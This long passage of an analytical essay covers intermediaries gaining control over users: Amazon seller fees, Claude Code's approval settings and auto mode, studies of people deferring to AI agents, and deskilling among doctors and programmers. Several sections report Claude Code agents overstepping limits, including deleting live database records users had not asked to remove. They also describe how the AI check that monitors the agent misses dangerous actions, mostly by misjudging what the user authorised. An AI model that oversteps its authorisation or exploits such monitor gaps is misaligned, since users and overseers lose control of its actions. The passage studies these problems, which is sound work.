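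Amazon replies that advertisers never pay more than they bid, and that they base their bids on their results, whatever they believe about the auction. It says the average cost of a click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, while the share of clicks that led to a purchase rose by 24% from 2021 to 2025. These figures suggest that advertisers got better value, but they don't settle the dispute, because clicks might have become cheaper without the added price. *Amazon's answer to the FTC is that the auction is unknowable* (Dina, 2026) reports that Amazon also concedes nobody can predict the minimum prices in its auctions. Sellers can see what they paid, but this makes it hard for them to check why.

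### Telling a fair price from a charge on lock-in

Amazon has a good argument that much of the increase pays for extra service. It says that FBA costs 70% less per unit than comparable premium services from other major US carriers, and that US sellers averaged more than $290,000 in sales in 2024. In a survey it cites, 92% of Amazon sellers called its pricing fair, and 88% said their profit margins were at least as high there as elsewhere. Some increases also reflect rising costs. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Tacks on 3.5% Fuel Surcharge to FBA Seller Fees* reports that when Amazon added the surcharge in April 2026, the US Postal Service, UPS and FedEx were raising their charges too.

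The comparison with other carriers is useful evidence that FBA is not overpriced as a delivery service. But a seller might prefer a slower, cheaper carrier and choose FBA only to get the Prime badge. A better test would be to let sellers keep the badge and their search ranking with any carrier that delivered fast enough. If they still chose FBA at the same price, the fee would reflect the value of the service.

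Cost data could also help, since costs alone can't explain a fee that rises much faster than the cost of providing the service. The institute points out that Amazon's worldwide fees from sellers and advertisers in the first half of 2023 matched its entire $82 billion bill for fulfilment, including delivery of its own goods. But those fees also cover other costs, such as running the website, and Amazon does not publish its profit from these fees.

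Prices that depend on where a sale took place are more revealing. In 2023, sellers paid Amazon $3.77 to ship a 13-ounce item bought on its site and $8.25 to ship the same item bought elsewhere. Part of the gap may reflect savings from shipping Amazon customers' orders together, rather than a penalty for selling elsewhere. Still, the higher fee makes it expensive for a seller who keeps all its stock with Amazon to sell on other sites too.

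New sellers have no reviews, rankings or stock on Amazon to lose. Knox and Milani report that only 165,000 registered in 2025, over 40% fewer than the year before and the lowest number in at least a decade. If newcomers refuse terms that similar established sellers accept, the established sellers may be staying because of what they would lose by leaving. That would also support the claim that they would have refused today's arrangement as a single offer. But tariffs and competition from well-reviewed products could also deter newcomers, so the drop is only suggestive.

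### Why the take rate gives a late warning

By 2014, sellers had been moving stock into Amazon's warehouses for eight years, and the average take rate was still only 19%. They had also been collecting reviews and search rankings they could not take elsewhere. By Emerson's measure, Amazon's power over them was growing throughout, whatever it charged. A seller who judged its dependence by its fees would have seen little to worry about.

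Fees can also stay flat or rise only slightly after sellers have become dependent. Amazon did not raise its US referral and FBA fees in 2025, and announced an average increase of 8 cents per unit in FBA fees for 2026. Amazon may have limited increases because of competition, lower costs or caution before a trial, so the small changes aren't evidence that sellers could now leave more easily.

Some changes barely affect the take rate. Amazon now holds sellers' money until at least seven days after delivery, whereas it used to pay them soon after shipping. If a seller takes $1,000 a day and the money arrives ten days later than before, the seller has $10,000 less cash to buy stock with, although Amazon's share of each sale is the same. When Amazon loses a seller's goods, it also now repays its own estimate of what they cost to make, instead of their selling price.

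## Usage records: how much users let AI systems decide

Fees are only a late sign that control is passing to an intermediary. AI companies can observe control more directly by recording when a user approves an action, refuses one, interrupts the system or stops reviewing its actions.

Some of the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The figures cover programmers who let Claude Code, a coding agent, act on their computers without asking first, and other people who let Claude tell them in conversation what is true, who is right or what to do. Anthropic's staff did most of this research on their own company's products, so the few independent studies are especially useful.

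### From approving actions to interrupting them

Claude Code edits files and runs commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from listing a folder to deleting a database. In early 2026, it asked the user to approve each of these actions by default, but users could choose other settings, including full auto-approval, which let it act without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic took the gradual increase as a sign that trust builds slowly.

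Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced people interrupted about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation.

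Interruptions could rise even if users paid no more attention than before. Users who approve each action can stop Claude by refusing the next one, but once they turn on auto-approval, interrupting is the main way to stop it in the middle of a task. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing information or a correction, but 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. The higher rate is therefore good evidence that many experienced users still watch what Claude is doing, but weaker evidence that they watch closely.

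The comparison doesn't follow typical newcomers as they gain experience, either. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start, and those who disliked it may have stopped using it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and early January 2026. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These users supervised less and got better results, although they work for the company that makes the product.

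Anthropic also sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Claude classified each action and tended to overcount human involvement, marking it where there was none, so the true shares of actions involving a person are probably lower.

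### How automatic approval became the default

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced an optional Claude Code setting called auto mode (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). A second AI model reviews Claude's riskier actions in place of the user. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a review. If the reviewing model blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

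Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users by 10 July. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Larger organisations and customers using Claude through cloud providers still had to turn it on themselves. On 22 October, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the three plans the following week. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that auto mode is now the built-in default in the latest versions of Claude Code for the terminal and the code editor VS Code.

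The October change went further than the evidence Anthropic published with it, which covered only Claude Code. As the February study noted, software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before release. People have fewer chances to catch mistakes when an agent handles their email or accounts.

In August, Anthropic justified the new default by pointing out that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action, up from the 93% it had reported in March. It suspected that many users were approving by reflex. But users rejected 39% of the plans in which Claude described what it intended to do before starting.

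Even a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of requests if 97% are harmless, so that approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But other figures suggest that many people no longer wanted to be asked. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed certain commands without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks turned off.

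Auto mode therefore affected users differently depending on how they had been handling Claude's requests. It set aside their broadest standing rules, which added a check for users who had been letting Claude run anything, but users who had read every request carefully lost a check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledged in March that the change was "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers.

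Users could return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, and Anthropic did not change defaults that users had pinned. But a default still influences people who never consider the question, as Vonk (2026) points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, although he had already chosen auto mode for all his own work. The share of sessions under auto-approval was a fair guide to users' choices before August, but since then it has also depended on Anthropic's choice of default.

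### The test behind the change

Anthropic supported its decision with an experiment. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in a specially built environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did no damage.

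The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The AI check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures for how often the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest:

| | AI check blocked it | AI check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

If Anthropic had used both, so that either could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the AI check stopped on its own.

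The testers also became less careful as they handled more requests. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the AI check's refusal rate stayed the same. Fatigue explains only part of their poor performance, because even early in a session they approved about five of every six dangerous commands.

No real work was at risk in this experiment, and the testers, who were paid to take part in a coding study, may have thought their job was to finish the coding. An engineer who could damage their own company's database might have read more carefully. The experiment is good evidence that a long series of approval requests is a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show that the 13.6% rate applies to every programmer.

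Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer one result. It reports that among its business customers, people who used auto mode completed about 25% more proposed code changes. Willison, an outside developer, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he points out that the AI check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

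In an earlier and much smaller test, Anthropic ran the AI check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Such mistakes bear directly on control because they concern what the user authorised. A person had noticed all 52 actions, either at the time or afterwards, so a careful reviewer might do better than the check.

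Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Claude did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the settings themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review for work that affects other teams. If many people do the same, riskier work will be more common in the manual sessions, which will account for some of the gap.

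All of these tests measure safety rather than user control. The AI check may well prevent more accidents than a bored user would, but users no longer see most actions before they happen, and Anthropic supplies both the agent and the system that restrains it. Users can add their own rules about what to block. The check should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Users can still overrule the system's decisions, but only if they know about them.

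### Did users lose control, or move it to plans?

These records can be read as showing that users have lost control in the way critics of delegation fear. Users began by approving each action, then approved almost everything without much thought, and then stopped seeing most requests. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, uses the approval figures to question how much human review is worth, although it too finds the situation more complicated than a total lack of review.

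The other reading is that users gave up control of single commands so that they could control plans, as Di Nucci's control paradox would suggest. A programmer who no longer reads a hundred requests a day can think harder about what Claude is building. Users rejected 3% of single actions and 39% of plans, which supports this reading.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

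People who knew more about the task handed over more work at a time, which is the opposite of what one would expect if delegating simply meant giving up. A typical instruction from a novice led Claude to take about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve. Researchers could verify success in 15% of sessions with novices, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up in 19% of cases and everyone else in 5–7%.

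Part of this pattern may come from how the study measured expertise. The AI model rated users on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. Someone whose session is going well will probably look more expert by those standards. The researchers compared sessions of similar type and value, which accounts for some differences between users but not for this effect.

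Execution decisions can also make it harder for users to switch companies, so the line between planning and execution matters less than it first appears. Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop asks Claude Code to build a page where customers can book repairs. She makes the planning decision that customers must pay a deposit. Claude makes an execution decision she never thinks about, which is how to store the bookings. If it stores them in a form that only one company's software can read, she will find it harder to move to another company later. Some of the decisions that make switching harder are therefore among the 80% that users leave to Claude.

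The larger difficulty is that a person can formally make a decision while following the agent's recommendation. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this in a 2026 randomised trial in which they asked 50 professional data analysts to work with Claude Code on a problem with no single right answer. According to KIberblick's German report on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the analysts had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

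The analysts had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. A hidden coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts agreed with the agent 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had ignored it.

The coin flips also strongly influenced the final advice. The researchers could predict 82% of the analysts' recommendations just from knowing which methods the agent had favoured. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. More than half of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had given them, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

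The trial is a serious problem for the view that control has moved safely to plans. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the expert still makes the decisions that matter. These analysts did make them, in that nobody stopped them from choosing the other method, but a coin flip largely determined what they chose. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority and the agent had much of the real authority. A study that uses transcripts to determine who decided could easily credit such decisions to the user.

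Still, both options were reasonable, so following the agent did not lead the analysts into error. Someone with no strong view might sensibly accept a good argument from a capable colleague. The analysts may also have had weaker opinions than they would about their own work, because they had only just met the problem, it was invented, and they had no reason to care about the cooperative. The exact figures deserve some caution, since there were only 50 participants and KIberblick says the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 had begun. But the effect is too large for these weaknesses to account for it. The greater concern is that if thousands of analysts use the same agent and it always favours the same method, their conclusions will shift in the same direction without any of them noticing anything unusual.

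People can also keep control by checking finished work. Before programmers add a change to shared code, a colleague usually reviews it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied this at 718 firms by comparing those that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers were evidently checking the changes and not simply approving them all. Review became a bottleneck that kept firms from getting the full benefit of faster coding.

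*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) reports that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive among 669 developers who began working with AI agents. The same thing happened among 228 developers on projects where no agents were active, so the agents were probably not the cause. The developers who worked with agents also tested their code slightly more and wrote much longer descriptions of their changes.

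These studies suggest that many programmers have given up control over single commands, lost little by doing so, and still examine the results. It is much less certain whether they control the plans. They reject many plans, but they may also accept preferences without recognising them as the agent's. The 39% figure covers only plans that users asked to see or that Claude presented, so it leaves out people like Vonk, who has also stopped using Claude Code's separate planning mode.

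The change of default does not clearly meet the test for a cumulative transfer of control. Each step saved users time, but they can switch back with one keyboard shortcut. A quarter of sessions already began with the checks off before Anthropic changed the default, so many users would apparently have accepted the final arrangement if it had been offered all at once. Other things are more likely to make leaving difficult, such as code that nobody at the firm has read or skills that programmers no longer practise.

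### When people hand over their judgment

Someone who asks Claude whether a partner is being cruel can't test the answer the way a programmer can run code, and may care far more about it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that conversations like this could lead people away from the facts or their own values. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

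They illustrate the problem with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the land is only scrub. It might leave her knowing that the forest is valuable but press her into ranking economic needs above it. Or she might know the facts and her own mind, but be short of time and ask the system to write her public comment, which then fails to express her view. The study has a name for each risk:

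| Kind of disempowerment potential | What could happen | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The AI system confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The user adopts the system's view of what is right or who is good | A user trusts no ethical guidance except the system's |
| Action distortion | The system takes over actions that ought to express the user's values | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

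The ratings measure a conversation's potential to disempower the user, so a conversation can receive a high rating even if the user came to no harm. A doctor has a similar potential to disempower patients, because the doctor controls their prescriptions and much of what they know about their own health. Whether a patient loses anything depends on how the doctor uses that control.

The researchers don't count the loss of a skill by itself. They also don't count deferring to someone else, unless it leads to false beliefs or to judgments and actions that conflict with the person's own values.

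The study covers 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service, Claude.ai, from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models rather than people reviewed the conversations. One model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. The counts are still approximate, because a one-level error can turn a moderate rating into a severe one.

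Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for the other two kinds were each between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

The rate also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. Claude Code's records therefore come from the area where this risk is lowest.

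In most of the worrying conversations, users asked Claude to judge whether they were in the wrong or to tell them what to say. They seldom argued with the reply. Some asked for complete romantic messages and later came back for more. A user who sends whatever Claude writes keeps her formal authority, since she reads each message and could rewrite it, but Claude has most of the real authority over how she treats her partner.

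In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018%, a user had acted on Claude's advice in a way that conflicted with their own values. Some had sent messages Claude drafted and immediately regretted it because the words did not feel like their own. These rates are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice won't go back to the same conversation to mention it.

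### Why the share of worrying conversations rose

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked further back using over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

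People discussed personal topics such as relationships and health more often by the end of the period. This shift explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose among conversations on the same high-risk topics.

New models may have contributed too, since the sharpest rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rate climbed over several months, and it should have jumped at the release if the new models were solely responsible. The models may also have attracted different users, or led existing users to bring different problems.

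Another possibility is that users became more trusting. Conversations with Claude increasingly showed signs of severe distress or crisis. It seems unlikely that the whole population became so much more vulnerable within a year, but people may have grown more comfortable telling it about their problems. If so, they were giving Claude a larger role in their lives one conversation at a time, as the theory of gradual handover predicts.

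The rise could also come from a change in who gives ratings. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 have disempowerment potential and 200 are complaints about simple failures, such as code that doesn't run. If a better model eliminates 150 of those complaints, the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 5.9% (50 of 850), even though those 50 conversations are unchanged.

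The researchers could not separate these explanations and think several probably apply. The increase is a reason to keep measuring, and it fits the idea that people hand over more as they get used to an AI system, but it doesn't yet show that any particular person did so.

### How approval ratings could reward ceding judgment

Users gave a higher proportion of thumbs up to conversations rated as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to the average conversation. This was true for all three kinds of disempowerment potential and across topics.

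One likely reason is that users rate answers before they see the consequences. Suppose a man is furious with his brother and asks Claude who is right. Claude could take his side and write a devastating message for him to send, or it could ask what he wants the relationship to be like in a year. The first answer feels more helpful that evening, when he rates it, and his thumbs up remains even if he regrets the message a month later.

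The ratings of people who were visibly affected fit this explanation. Users who had acted against their own values, and often said they regretted it, gave fewer thumbs up than average. Users who had adopted a false belief gave more, presumably because they did not know it was false. Approval is therefore a particularly poor guide when users don't realize they have been misled.

This matters because companies use people's preferences to train AI systems. They commonly build a preference model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. If people prefer verdicts and ready-made messages, the assistant may learn to provide more of them. As with the travellers whose combined choices closed Ithaca's railway, no single choice has much effect. A user who clicks a thumbs up is judging one conversation, but together these clicks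 can influence how the assistant treats everyone, including people who would rather make up their own minds.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models rewarded such answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgment, and used Claude to generate 32 answers to each. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples of those answers. The share of selected answers that took over the user's judgment barely changed as the samples grew, whereas it would have risen if the model strongly rewarded such answers.

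The preference model did not push Claude strongly towards taking over people's decisions, but it did not push Claude away from doing so. This is more reassuring than the raw ratings. Anthropic trained the model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, and companies also train assistants on written principles, which can counteract what users reward in the moment. A company that relied more on ratings might get a different result.

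Some high ratings may also be justified. Some people who ask for a direct answer need one, and a person in an abusive relationship may be right to approve of a conversation that described the relationship plainly. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left more of the decision to them.

### What single conversations cannot show

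Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately. This works for studying a single exchange, but a gradual transfer of control happens over many. Suppose someone asks Claude to write one difficult email in January, five in March and all of them by June. Each conversation might look harmless. Analyzing the transcripts one at a time would also give the same result for her as for many people who each asked for help once, even though only she is relying on Claude more over time.

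A transcript also can't show what else was going on in the user's life. The user may have asked friends the same question, already decided and wanted only help with the wording, or ignored the advice. The researchers could detect a real effect only when the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

All the conversations came from Anthropic's consumer service. Other assistants may flatter their users more or less than Claude, and people who want companionship may choose a different product from people who want help with code. Someone who checks Claude's answers against another assistant's is less dependent on either, but Anthropic's records would include only that person's conversations with Claude. The researchers published their instructions for rating conversations so that other companies could run the same analysis.

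The records come closest to showing exit cost in conversations where users appeared unable to manage without Claude. Some asked it to decide things as small as whether to eat or shower first, and became distressed about message limits. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had broken down or the user had rejected them. By Emerson's account, this makes the user more dependent on Claude. But a single conversation cannot show whether Claude gradually replaced friends and family or whether the user turned to it because their support was already gone.

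## Studies of skill: whether people can take the work back

The people who asked Claude whether to eat or shower first were entitled to decide for themselves, but the right to take a task back is little use to someone who can no longer do it. A skill can fade through disuse, but practice may restore it. A person may also never acquire the skill because an AI system did the work from the start, and would then need full training to take over. Or someone may have the skill but pay less attention because she expects the system to catch whatever she misses. That makes her a worse supervisor immediately, although she might recover as soon as she worked alone.

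### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

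The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Given the margin of error, the fall could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

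Some of the fall may have come from a change in patients or workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations in the second period, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. That difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

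Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to spot an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during AI-assisted colonoscopies, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to overreliance. The study is therefore better evidence of lapsing attention than of fading skill. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to take the AI away entirely and see whether the doctors' performance recovered.

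### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more.

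| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. All the other changes could have been due to chance, so the trial showed no lasting loss or gain.

The trial could still have missed a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a final detection rate between about 23% and 31%, and the low end would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some deskilling. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are presumably the easiest to overlook.

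Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that wanted to give up AI, but less so one whose doctors use it on some days and work without it on others.

Other evidence on colonoscopy is fairly reassuring. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, and the doctors who already found the most adenomas improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* described this as reassuring, though three years of ordinary practice might have improved the doctors anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling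 among clinicians, the Polish one.

### Programmers who learned less

The experienced doctors already had a skill they could lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new skill when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

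The AI group averaged about four points less on the 27-point quiz, which the paper reports as a 17% gap. They were not significantly faster either, although four people in the other group ran out of time and nobody in the AI group did. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to work out how to fix them. Over half of the programmers had been coding for at least seven years, and they too scored lower with AI, so the problem is not limited to beginners.

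Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| What they asked the AI to do | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Answer a few questions, then write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
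| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed it all the work, and scored far higher. This suggests that a programmer can use AI heavily and still learn. But the participants chose their own approach, and the groups were tiny. People curious enough to ask how the code works might have learned more with any tool.

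Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it measured what they had learned in about half an hour, not whether they would have caught up within a week or could take over a real project a year later. The assistant in the study only answered questions. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, which require less thought about what to ask.

In their first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second, after explicit warnings. These participants may just have wanted to finish a paid task quickly. Still, some people won't work unaided even for an hour after agreeing to.

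Leaving an intermediary can be much harder for people who never learned the skill than for people whose skill has faded. Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop hires an assistant, and the AI system handles every supplier order from the assistant's first day. The owner dealt with suppliers for years and could probably relearn the job, but the assistant would have to learn it from scratch. Once the owner retires, nobody in the shop can teach it.

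### Employees who become supervisors

Many companies are moving people from doing work to checking it. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) covers more than 20 companies in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. The researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan. In October, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) discussed the findings alongside the theory of gradual disempowerment, but described the workplace evidence as much narrower.

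The companies' AI tools generally took over the first draft or the first search. An insurance company, for example, wanted its inspectors to review AI-prepared summaries instead of searching through manuals. Some customer service staff now supervise a bot's conversations rather than having their own. Armstrong and Shah compare these roles to those of pilots and power station operators, who have supervised automated systems for decades. Such jobs can be interesting and well paid, but employers often struggle to fill other supervisory jobs, such as minding a factory machine.

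The study found no consistent effect on how much skill workers needed. Some tools helped beginners do unfamiliar work, while others required as much expertise as before, or more. The drug company BMS used AI to draft parts of its applications for regulatory approval. A beginner could have put such an application together by asking human experts, but couldn't safely use the AI draft because they couldn't tell whether it was right.

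A company that stops hiring beginners can lose a skill even if none of its employees forgets anything. Kulveit and colleagues' anticipatory disinvestment would work this way. Armstrong and Shah saw no significant layoffs linked to AI, but they note a slowdown in hiring junior software engineers. They could not tell whether AI had caused it or companies were acting on what they expected AI to do. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. Neither set of interviews measured anyone's skills. Armstrong and Shah conclude that training institutions may need to produce more experts in fields such as medicine, even if employers want fewer beginners for now.

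Companies also became more inclined to buy AI tools than to build their own. This was probably sensible, since specialist suppliers could often make the tools more cheaply. But a company that never learns how its tools work will find it harder to judge a supplier's claims or manage without that supplier.

The study covers mostly large, established firms, and its interviews ended just as those firms were starting to discuss agents. It therefore describes people who review drafts and answers better than it describes people who supervise an agent through hours of work.

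### How supervising agents could make people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising an agent weakens the abilities the supervisor needs. This is a position paper based on earlier research, with no new experiment.

An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Its user is usually trying to finish a job while checking the agent, and begins to approve requests without much thought, as the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment did. The user also does less of the work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it. When the agent eventually makes a serious mistake, the user who should catch it is out of practice and has lost track of what the agent was doing. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983, because the more a machine can do, the less prepared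 its operator is to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval could change the agents, much as thumbs-up ratings could. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, and a company trains its agents on those approvals, the agents will learn to produce more output like that, making them even harder to check. This is plausible but not inevitable, since the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested barely rewarded answers that took over users' judgment.

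The argument has its strongest support on attention, from both Anthropic's experiment and the Polish study. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Some of what Mitchell and colleagues cite is programmers' own accounts or brain recordings from people writing essays with AI, and neither shows that someone could no longer supervise an agent. The Norwegian trial tested for a lasting loss more directly and did not find one.

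They propose a long list of remedies, some for the developers who build agents and some for the organisations that use them. The remedies address different problems:

| Problem | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| Attention lapses | Ask for approval only where it needs human judgment, group related actions into one review, schedule breaks, and share long tasks among several people |
| The reviewer defers to the agent | Have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, and offer a choice of options instead of a yes or no |
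| Skill fades | Have people regularly do the task without AI |
| The reviewer never learned the skill | Give the job of reviewing only to people who know the work |
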